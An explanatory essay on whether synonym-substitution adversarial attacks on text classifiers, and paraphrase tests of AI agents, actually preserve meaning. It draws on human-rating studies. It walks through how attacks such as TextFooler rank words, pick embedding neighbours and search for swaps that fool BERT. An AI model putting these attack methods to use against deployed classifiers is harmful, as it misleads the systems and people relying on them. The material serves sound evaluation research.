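# Meaning preservation in text adversarial attacks and what it implies for perturbation tests of AI agents

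## How text attacks and agent perturbation tests work

In a perturbation test, researchers deliberately change a system's input and check whether its behaviour changes. If they reword a text with the aim of preserving its meaning, a change in behaviour counts against the system, because it should respond the same way to two texts that mean the same thing. From 2018 on, researchers in natural language processing ran many tests of this kind on text classifiers, programs that sort a text into a category such as "positive review" or "negative review". Swapping a handful of words was often enough to make a good classifier fail, though human raters later judged that many of the swaps had changed the text's meaning. Researchers now give reworded tasks to AI agents, which book flights or handle refunds, and interpret a fall in the success rate in much the same way. The early classifiers are obsolete,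 and their scores don't show how robust current models are, but their history matters because the agent tests rely on the same reasoning.

### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The idea comes from image classification, where an attacker can change the classifier's answer by adding a tiny amount to the value of many pixels, while the picture looks the same to a person. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, write the condition in the form that image research uses. The altered input is $x^* = x + \Delta x$, the size of the change obeys $\|\Delta x\|_p < \varepsilon$, and the classifier's answer for $x^*$ differs from its answer for $x$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the picture still shows the same thing, so nobody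 has to check this separately.

Words are discrete, so in language "all changes are perceptible" (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*), and replacing one word can drastically change the meaning of a document. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Shakespeare. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes only one of the eight words but removes the compliment.

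Attackers therefore replaced invisibility with sameness of meaning. For Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, a valid adversarial example has to satisfy two conditions:

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Here $F$ is the classifier and $\mathrm{Sim}$ scores how similar the two texts are. The inequality is reversed from the image condition because $\mathrm{Sim}$ scores similarity rather than distance. Unlike the distance between two pictures, which is a measurement, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is one program's estimate of whether people would take two texts to mean the same thing, and it can be wrong.

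### A synonym substitution attack on one film review

A synonym substitution attack is an automated search that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier gives a wrong answer. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for such attacks, divides them into four parts: a source of candidate words, a search method, a set of constraints and a goal. The paper's example is a five-word review, "Perfect performance by the actor". The classifier, a version of the 2018 language model BERT, which was trained to guess hidden words, labels the review positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, changes "perfect" to "spotless", and the classifier then labels the review negative with 100% confidence.

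TextFooler sends texts to the classifier and uses only the confidence scores it returns, so it needs no access to the inside of the model. It finds candidate replacements for a word using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of related meaning close together. It takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity (a closeness score with a maximum of 1) above 0.7. For example, "spotless" is a neighbour of "perfect".

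Even a review this short allows too many combinations to try them all. Five words with 50 substitutes each, plus the option of leaving each word alone, make $51^5$ versions, or about 345 million. So the order of search matters. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label $Y$ drops:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting a word is enough to flip the answer, the formula also adds the rise in the wrong label's score. The attack starts with the words that have the largest scores and leaves function words such as "the" unchanged. In the example, nearly all the praise comes from "perfect", so it is the obvious first target. Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, BERT still classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly after the attack, compared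 with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

Each candidate must then pass automatic rules called constraints. TextFooler requires the replacement to be the same part of speech, so only an adjective can replace "perfect". It also turns the old and new text into vectors with a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and rejects the swap if the vectors' similarity falls below a threshold. No person reads the sentence during the search, so a swap that changes the meaning is rejected only if it fails a constraint.

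The attack here aims for any wrong label, though an attacker can also target a particular one. If several candidates flip the answer, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence scores as most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The classifier mislabels the five-word review after the first swap. On full-length film reviews, which averaged 215 words, TextFooler used about 1,100 queries per review and changed 6% of the words, reducing BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a change that fools the model. For these reviews, it is about 85%.

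The best-known attacks of the period differ mainly in where they get their candidates:

- TextFooler takes nearest neighbours in an embedding space that its makers chose because it had been tuned for finding synonyms.
- GeneticAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, takes the eight nearest neighbours in a similarly tuned space and keeps the four that a language model ranks as the best fit with the surrounding words.
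- PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, looks up synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and replaces a name with another name of the same type, such as one place with another.
- BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) present in *BERT-ATTACK*, feeds BERT the sentence with the word still in it and takes the model's top predictions for that position.
- BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) present in *BAE*, hides the word, or opens a gap beside it, and takes BERT's guesses for the blank.

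Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, attribute the last two techniques the other way round, but the original papers are clear. The difference matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, if the attack hides "cat" in "I like the cat", then "dog" fits the blank just as well. Garg and Ramakrishnan concede that BERT may offer "bad" for the blank in "the food was good", and they rely on a sentence-similarity filter to catch it. BERT guesses words that fit the context, and many of them are not synonyms of the original word.

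### Agents and graders

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It calls a tool, reads the output, chooses its next step, and repeats this until it stops. The model reads the user's instruction, tool descriptions that explain what each tool does and which arguments it takes, and tool outputs, such as a list of flights with times and prices. A tester can reword any of these.

The grader is the procedure that decides whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, defines a task as $\tau = (d, S_0, \mathcal{T}, v)$, where $d$ is the description in words, $S_0$ the starting state, $\mathcal{T}$ the set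 of tools and $v$ a verifier that compares the starting and final states and returns 1 or 0. For a travel task, the verifier checks that the reservation has the status "confirmed" and the right passenger's name.

Graders can check for an exact outcome. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent talks to a simulated customer in settings such as a shop's returns desk, and each task is stored with the database changes that a correct agent would make. In one example, the agent passes only if it makes a single change to the database, returning a specific item from a specific order with the refund going to a specific credit card, and if its messages to the customer contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The grader does not check which records the agent looks up or how it words the rest of its replies.

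A strict grader can also fail an agent that did well. Anthropic describes a case from a successor to that benchmark in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had planned for, but the grader scored it as a failure. This is a false alarm, meaning a recorded failure where the fault lies in the test item or its answer key.

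### Matched pairs and metamorphic relations

To test an agent against rewording, a tester runs it on a matched pair: a clean task and a perturbed copy with the same starting state and the same grader. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this for whole benchmarks and report a ratio,

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

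where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the success rate on the original instructions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ the rate on paraphrases. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Their example of a harmless paraphrase is "cancel my subscription" against "end my plan". A second ratio of the same form covers changes to the agent's surroundings, such as tool outputs with their fields in a new order, dates in another format or renamed parameters. Agents that stumble over these show, in their words, "practical brittleness". Unlike TextFooler, this kind of test does not hunt for the wording that does most damage; Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure natural variation and exclude adversarial attacks.

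An agent can also fail a task it passed a minute earlier, even if nothing has changed. A single matched pair therefore proves little, so testers have to repeat runs and compare pass rates.

The perturbed copy is graded with the answer key written for the original. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses programs whose output is hard to check. Suppose a program reports the shortest route from $x$ to $y$ through a large network. Confirming that no shorter route exists may be impractical, but the tester can also ask for the route from $y$ to $x$. If the two lengths differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester never learns the right length. A rule like this, about how the results for related inputs must be related, is called a metamorphic relation. It holds only under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues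 note that this test does not work on a directed graph, such as a map of a town with one-way streets, because the routes there and back can differ in length without any bug.

For language, the usual relation is that inputs with the same meaning should give results that agree. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym that keeps the sentiment should not change the predicted sentiment label. The same relation would describe TextFooler equally well. Other relations require the answer to change. If a text says that one company bought another and the tester swaps the names, a program that extracts who bought whom should swap them too. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports on a project that collected 191 relations from the research literature, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000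 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2, which newer models have since overtaken. The failure rate averaged 18% across the relations and reached 80% for some.

Gupta adapts the idea to agents and calls it the "action metamorphic relation". The agent may take different steps and write different messages after a rewording, so comparing its text would be pointless. The relation instead requires the same verdict on the final state, $v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0)$, where $S_f$ is the state after the original task and $S'_f$ is the state after the reworded one.

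### The inference that both kinds of test share

In Gupta's headline result, agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, succeeded in 96.9% of runs (155 of 160) with the original task descriptions and 88.1% (141 of 160) at the benchmark's medium level of perturbation. Gupta takes the drop to reveal "real brittleness to paraphrasing", but the medium level also adds irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, so paraphrase may not be the only cause. The argument has the same form as the one Jin and colleagues used for BERT, which is that a system is brittle if it does well on the originals but worse on altered versions with the same right answers.

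The second step is a claim about the text, and a success rate cannot confirm it. The usual justification, as Morris and colleagues state it, is that the correct output stays the same as long as the meaning does. They note an exception: if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct output. A more common worry is that the swap changes the meaning. TextFooler's replacement of "perfect" with "spotless" is easy to accept, but it also changed "impossibly contrived situations" in a review to "impossibly engineered circumstances", and "contrived" is a criticism in a way that "engineered" is not. If a swap removes the criticism from a review, a classifier that stops calling the review negative has made no mistake, but the attack still counts as a success.

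Rewording an agent's instructions can also change the task. Suppose a customer has both a magazine subscription and a phone plan with one company, and the tester rewords "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan". An agent that ends the phone plan has followed the new instruction, but the grader records a failure because it still checks whether the magazine subscription was cancelled.

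## What human raters found when asked whether meaning was preserved

The most direct way to check whether a swap changed a text's meaning is to show people both versions and ask. Jin and colleagues did this for TextFooler and concluded that people saw little difference. Later groups asked a more pointed question, and their raters scored the same attack much lower.

### What an attack has to preserve

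Early attack papers each had their own idea of a successful attack, so their success rates were hard to compare. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues propose a common definition. The altered text has to fool the model, and it also has to meet whichever of four kinds of requirement the situation calls for. They illustrate each kind by breaking it in Shakespeare's line about the summer's day:

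- The semantic requirement is that the text keeps its meaning. The swap to "winter's" breaks it.
- The grammatical requirement is that the change adds no errors. "Shall I compares thee" breaks it, although any reader can still tell what the line means.
- The overlap requirement limits how many characters may change. Misspellings such as "5umm3r's day" soon use up the allowance.
- The non-suspicion requirement is that readers don't notice any tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

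Morris and colleagues call all four "constraints", and either people or programs can judge whether a text meets them. Which ones apply depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. People who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind, provided it still says the same thing. A researcher who reuses the original label as the answer key normally relies on the semantic constraint. To check it, Morris and colleagues propose asking people how strongly they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). A text passes if its average is at least 4 ("agree").

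A pass mark suits a classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong. But a translation can be wrong to different degrees, and a perturbed input can lose a little of its meaning or most of it. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore compare the damage to the input with the damage to the output. They point out that if nobody measures the damage to the input, "he's very friendly" counts as a valid perturbation of "he's very adversarial".

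Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the original input and the perturbed one. Let $s_0$ be the similarity between the system's normal translation and a reference translation, and $s_1$ the same score after the perturbation. The relative damage to the output is

$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0}\right)$$

and the attack succeeds if $s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1$. This is the same as $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$, so the translation has to lose a larger share of its meaning than the input did. A change that costs the input 10% and the translation 30% scores 1.2 and counts as a success. If both lose 30%, the score is exactly 1, and the system has done no more than pass the damage on.

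Michel and colleagues had French and English speakers rate 2,100 sentence pairs on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning, or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (same meaning, with both sentences well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers used the ratings to choose an automatic substitute for $s$. They chose a measure of shared character sequences, whose correlation with the ratings for the French inputs was 0.59, far from perfect but higher than that of two common alternatives.

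They used this stand-in to score three attacks, each of which changed up to three words. One attack, like TextFooler, replaced a word with a near neighbour in an embedding space, but it used the translation system's own space, which had not been tuned for synonyms. It turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "interrogez faire cela ?", where "interrogez" means "interrogate". For one French-to-English system, the inputs kept a similarity of 0.776 and the translations lost 0.152, which adds up to 0.93. A sum below 1 means that, on this measure, the attack harmed the input more than the output. The neighbour swaps also scored below 1 in the other eleven combinations of language, system and vocabulary type.

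Only an attack that scrambled letters inside words, as in "Puorquoi", consistently scored above 1. The measure may overrate this attack, because a scrambled word keeps all its letters. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this, and under a measure that recognises synonyms, the neighbour swaps scored as closer to the original for Czech and German inputs, but not for French.

### "Similar" and "the same meaning"

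To evaluate their TextFooler attack, Jin and colleagues took 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first. Two university-educated native English speakers compared each attacked sentence with its original and chose "similar", "ambiguous" or "dissimilar". With these answers scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. An average of 0.91 means the judges chose "similar" between 82% and 91% of the time, depending on how many of the other answers were "ambiguous".

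It is not quite clear whether the judges thought they were rating similarity or meaning. Jin and colleagues first describe the question as whether the new sentence is similar to the old one, and later as whether it "retains the meaning". In both descriptions, the judges chose from answers about similarity. The review sentences averaged 20 words, and the attack changed about three words in each, so the two versions would look alike even if the changes altered the meaning. Jin and colleagues also list swaps that pick the wrong sense of a word. In one, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

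Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, offers a ready-made questionnaire that asks workers to rate similarity from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues warn that synonym attacks score well on it because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. They instead asked workers whether they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Workers saw the passages side by side, in random order, with the changed characters highlighted. For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues collected ten answers on each of 100 successful attacks.

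On a scale where 3 meant "not sure", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well short of 4. TextFooler's scores were similarly low on all three of its datasets, with 3.41 on long film reviews, 3.37 on single sentences from reviews and 3.05 on Yelp reviews of businesses.

Both groups tested TextFooler on the single-sentence film reviews. Rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, the 3.37 becomes 0.59, compared with 0.91 from the first pair of judges. The wording of the question may explain much of this gap, but the studies also differed in other ways. Jin and colleagues used sentences that fooled an older kind of network, whereas Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, which took slightly more swaps to fool. The first judges were two screened volunteers. Morris and colleagues used a crowd of paid workers and highlighted the changed words, which drew the workers' attention to them. Morris and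 colleagues don't report ratings of the same sentence pairs under both wordings, which would be needed to separate these causes.

The workers' answers were also noisy. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five options for each pair, although this measure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers. The workers didn't give everything low ratings, since a stricter version of TextFooler averaged about 4 on the same question.

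An average near "not sure" could mean that every attack blurred the meaning a little, or that some preserved it and others destroyed it. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on film reviews, and the nine in which TextFooler fooled BERT look more like a mixture. In one, "a passable date film" became "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept. In others, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", "powerful enough" became "pompous enough", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". A reader would have trouble agreeing that the last change preserved the critic's opinion.

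In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) examined six attack methods with a separate framework of automatic measures and guidelines for human raters. They too found that some methods preserved the content poorly.

### One swap at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked raters about single word swaps, because a rater who compares two long reviews may skim past the three or four words that differ. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on news articles and short Yelp reviews, and took 100 pairs of original and replacement words from each attack. Mechanical Turk workers saw each pair with no surrounding text and rated how far they agreed that replacing the first word with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. For another 100 swaps per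 attack, workers saw the changed word highlighted in an 11-word fragment of the text and rated whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Both tasks used a scale from "strongly disagree" (1) through "neutral" (4) to "strongly agree" (7). Hauser and colleagues averaged the ratings of ten workers for each pair shown alone and five for each pair shown in context.

Workers could easily misread even this question. In a trial run, many agreed that swapping antonyms such as "good" and "bad" preserves the meaning. They may have been judging whether both words fit the same context, because Hauser and colleagues then added instructions stressing that the question was about meaning and not about fit. The researchers also planted pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance", among the word pairs shown without context, and rejected workers who gave strange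 answers to them. For the swaps in context, they rejected anyone who finished five pairs in under a minute.

| Attack | Average score, words alone | Scored above 5, words alone | Average score, in context | Scored above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

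Every average is on the "disagree" side of neutral. About three quarters of TextFooler's swaps scored no higher than 5, which means "somewhat agree" and is not a demanding standard.

PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler when the workers saw only the words, but its average fell by more than a point when they also saw the context. PWWS takes its replacement words from WordNet, which lists synonyms for each sense of a word. Hauser and colleagues infer that the original word and its replacement were often related, but in a sense that the sentence didn't use.

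In context, BERT-Attack's swaps averaged 2.55, slightly below PWWS and almost a full point below TextFooler, and BAE came last. Both attacks draw on BERT's guesses and might have been expected to do better, since BERT reads the surrounding words. Li and colleagues had presented BERT-Attack partly as a fix for the poor "semantic preservation" of synonym lists and embedding neighbours. Hauser and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difference between fitting the context and keeping the meaning.

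### From single swaps to whole attacks

Most attacks change several words, and one bad swap can spoil a text. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every one of its swaps is acceptable. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of single swaps that raters accept, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

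where $N$ is the largest number of words that an attack may change. For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24 if a score of 5 is enough. An attack with a single swap is then valid 24% of the time. With two swaps the chance is $0.24^2$, or 5.8%, and with three it is $0.24^3$, or 1.4%.

The overall figure depends on how many attacks get by with one or two swaps. Suppose that 10% of successful attacks change one word, 15% change two and 75% change three. The sum is

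$$0.10 \times 0.24 + 0.15 \times 0.058 + 0.75 \times 0.014 \approx 0.043$$

This mix is invented, but the result is close to the real estimate. Using the numbers of swaps they had counted, Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of valid attacks at about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their main claim that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

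With only 100 rated swaps, the percentages are imprecise. A measured 24% is compatible with a true share of about 16% to 32%, which would make an attack with three swaps valid about 0.4% to 3.3% of the time. Under a stricter standard, where a swap needs a 6 ("agree"), TextFooler's share drops from 24% to 12%, and an attack with three swaps is valid about 0.2% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the formula multiplies the chances as if the swaps were independent, when each swap changes the text in which the attack chooses the next one. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and give two reasons why their estimate should, if anything, err in the attacks' favor.

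Their first reason is that the final swap tends to be milder than the earlier ones, because all the methods except PWWS choose, from the candidates that would make the attack succeed, the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. For longer attacks, this does help their case. Suppose raters would accept 40% of final swaps and 14% of earlier ones. In an attack with three swaps, the chance that all three pass is $0.40 \times 0.14 \times 0.14$, or 0.8%, which is lower than the 1.4% from the formula.

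In an attack with one swap, however, the only swap is also the last, so the attack would have a 40% chance of being valid instead of the 24% given by the formula. These short attacks make up most of the valid ones. With the invented mix above, the total share of valid attacks is therefore 5.4% instead of 4.3%, even though about 24% of all swaps are still acceptable. So this argument can make the estimate too low as easily as too high.

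The other reason is that people should be less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if each change would pass alone. Hauser and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it is reasonable, since small shifts can add up. But good swaps may also cluster, which they don't discuss and which would make more attacks valid. An attack on a text of plain words with close synonyms might make three acceptable swaps in a row. At the extreme, where the swaps in a text are either all good or all bad, 24% of three-swap attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%.

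If 24% of the swaps in three-swap attacks are acceptable, then at most 24% of those attacks can consist entirely of acceptable swaps, however the acceptable swaps are distributed among the attacks. At least three quarters of the attacks would therefore contain a change that raters did not accept. The 96% figure depends on the assumption that swaps are independent, but the finding that most of these attacks altered the meaning does not.

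One could also object that this definition fails a long review over a single odd word, even though the reviewer's meaning may still be clear. The raters in Morris and colleagues' study, who judged entire passages, were less harsh on TextFooler. Their average of 3.28 was slightly on the "agree" side of the middle of the scale, whereas the swaps that Hauser and colleagues showed in context averaged 3.47 on a scale whose middle is 4. Neither group rated the attack highly, but the 96% figure alone would lead a reader to expect much worse whole-passage scores.

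The ratings also don't show how often BERT would fail on valid inputs. On the news articles, TextFooler fooled BERT in 85% of attempts. If about 4% of those successes were valid, the attack found a valid failure in roughly three articles out of a hundred. But TextFooler stops as soon as it fools the model and doesn't keep looking for a version that a human reader would accept, so it may have missed valid failures in some of the other articles.

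### Paraphrases of whole sentences

Rabanser and colleagues' agent test rewords whole instructions. Its closest precedents are two studies from 2018 that paraphrased whole sentences. A program designed to paraphrase a sentence can change its meaning. Morris and colleagues write that paraphrases preserve meaning "by definition", but that is true only of real paraphrases.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a requested grammatical form. Their training data came from back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence from another language into English and pairs the result with an existing English version. From "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", the network could produce "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". If the requested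 form didn't suit the sentence, the rewrite could lose the meaning, as when the network turned the same original into "look at the time the thief comes".

Before using the network for attacks, Iyyer and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each of 100 sentence pairs as a grammatical paraphrase, an ungrammatical paraphrase or no paraphrase. The workers rated 18% to 22% of the network's outputs as no paraphrase, depending on how fully the request specified the grammar. Ordinary back-translation did about as well, at 18%. These outputs had already passed two automatic filters, one for shared wording and one for similarity of meaning. When Iyyer and colleagues tried a back-translation setting meant to produce more varied wordings, the workers rated 49% of the outputs as no paraphrase.

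About four in five of the network's outputs passed, but they weren't chosen because they fooled a model. When Iyyer and colleagues later checked paraphrases that did fool a model, they asked workers for the correct label, not whether the meaning was preserved.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, did ask about meaning after selection. They translated sentences into Portuguese and French and back again, and tried the resulting paraphrases until one changed the model's answer. To estimate whether a paraphrase $x'$ meant the same as the original $x$, they compared how likely the translation models were to produce each of them:

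$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

The division is there because, when a sentence has many good paraphrases, they share the probability, so a low $P(x' \mid x)$ doesn't by itself mean that $x'$ is a bad paraphrase. The cut-off for $S$ came from crowd workers' judgements of equivalence.

The models under attack answered questions about pictures or classified the sentiment of film reviews. At least ten workers rated each altered text from 1 ("completely unrelated") to 5 ("exactly the same meaning"), and Ribeiro and colleagues accepted it if the median was 4 or more. The program's top choice fooled the model and passed this rating in 36% of comparisons for picture questions and 26% for reviews. The remaining comparisons include cases where no paraphrase fooled the model, so they don't show how often meaning was lost. The success rates rose to 45% and 33% when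 a worker picked the closest match from the program's five best candidates.

Ribeiro and colleagues then turned individual paraphrases into general replacement rules, such as changing "color" to "colour", and kept only those that, according to their score, would preserve meaning at least 90% of the time. They showed 20 rules for each task to 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing and asked them to accept only rules that preserved meaning. On average, these experts accepted 17.3 of the rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of those for picture questions. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?". Another replaced "are" with "is", producing questions like "Where is the people gathered".

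Together, the rules that the experts accepted still changed 14.2% of the correct answers to picture questions and 10.9% of the correct sentiment labels. The British spelling of "color" alone changed 2.2% of the picture answers. Some of the early brittleness was therefore real, and strict human checking separated it from the errors in the test.

Whole-sentence paraphrases probably preserved meaning better than word swaps. Workers accepted around 80% of Iyyer and colleagues' outputs as paraphrases, compared with 24% of TextFooler's individual swaps in Hauser and colleagues' study. But nobody asked the same raters the same question about both kinds of change, and the three-point scale used for the paraphrases was more lenient, since a garbled sentence could still count as a paraphrase. The larger problem is that TextFooler's swaps came from successful attacks, while the paraphrases came from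 an unselected sample.

Paraphrases that change the meaning can make up a much larger share of the failures than of the whole test set. Suppose 80 of 100 paraphrases keep the meaning and 20 don't. A model changes its answer on 4 of the 80 and, reasonably, on 10 of the 20. A tester who assumes that all the paraphrases are sound will record 14 failures, 10 of which (71%) come from texts whose meaning changed. An agent test can have the same problem even if it doesn't search for damaging wordings. It may use only one rewording of each task, and most of these may be accurate, but the few that change the task are the most likely to appear among the failures.

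## Why the same label, good grammar or natural wording does not show the same meaning

Asking people whether two texts mean the same thing takes time, and raters often disagree. Researchers have therefore tended to use easier checks, such as whether the altered text has the same correct label, is grammatical, or reads as if a person wrote it. A text can pass all three checks after its meaning has changed, and it can fail some of them while keeping its meaning.

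The table below gives four examples. The ones about "powerful" and the cinema come from *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), a study of automatically generated test texts. The misspelling comes from *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), and "wherefore" is the exception that Morris and colleagues noted.

| Change | Same correct label? | Free of errors? | Looks like a person's wording? | Same meaning? |
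|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film review's "powerful" becomes "terrible" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reviewer watched the film at the cinema instead of at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A review's "graced" becomes "gaced" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Why" becomes "wherefore", and the task is to tell modern from early modern English | No | Yes | No | Yes |

People can judge a text's grammar and natural wording without seeing the original, but those judgments don't show whether the meaning has changed. Someone who reads that a film is "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" cannot tell that the critic wrote "powerful" rather than "terrible".

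Checking the label does involve the original text, but a label captures very little of a text's meaning. A sentiment label only records whether a review is positive or negative, so a change can preserve the label whatever else it does to the review. Whether a change preserves the label also depends on the task. Changing a review to say that the writer watched a film at the cinema instead of at home doesn't affect whether the review is positive. But if the task is to decide whether the statement "I went out for the movie" follows from the review, the label changes because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the original review contradicts that statement and the altered one supports it.

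### The same label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text*, measured all four properties for the same nine word-swapping attacks on sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews. In the study, 378 adults judged more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words. Each participant read five altered and five original texts one at a time, and said whether each was positive or negative, whether it respected grammar rules, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then compared four other altered texts with their originals and said whether the changes had introduced grammar errors and whether they had preserved the meaning, answering the meaning question with "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4).

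| Attack | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration | Errors introduced | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
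| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine | 71.86% | 60.33% | 40.6% | 2.11 |

FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack. CLARE, like BAE, uses a language model to fill in blanks. IGA, Kuleshov and PSO also search for damaging word swaps.

Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 88.78% of the untouched reviews that they gave the label in the dataset. The attacks probably account for that difference of about 17 percentage points, rather than for the full 28.14% of altered texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude people would put in a different class from the original. The ratings for meaning were much worse, with an average only just above "somehow".

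TextFooler's 85.9% on labels shows no statistically significant difference from the figure for untouched reviews, yet its average for meaning was only 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" (2) and "almost" (3). If a share $p$ of the answers were "yes" (4) and the rest were "no" (1), the average would be $1 + 3p$. Any "somehow" or "almost" answers would leave room for fewer "yes" answers, so an average of 2.47 means that at most 49% of the answers were an unqualified "yes". For Kuleshov, which did even better on labels, the same calculation gives at most 36%.

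Participants labelled one set of texts and rated the meaning of another, so the results can be used to compare attacks, but not to count the texts that kept their label and lost their meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues also deliberately included many heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of their words changed. Since meaning was preserved less well as more words changed, a typical attack may preserve meaning somewhat better than these averages suggest. FGA and IGA never changed more than 20% of the words, which probably helped them get the two best scores for meaning.

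A TextFooler rewrite printed by Tonni and colleagues suggests how a label can stay correct after a poor rewording. A critic praised a film for "social texture and realism that would be foreign in american teen comedies". The attack changed this to "social textures and lifelike that would be foreign in usa childish comedies". A reader can probably still tell that the critic prefers this film to the comedies. If so, the original label is still correct, a classifier that labels the reworded review negative is wrong, and it is reasonable to keep the item in a sentiment test.

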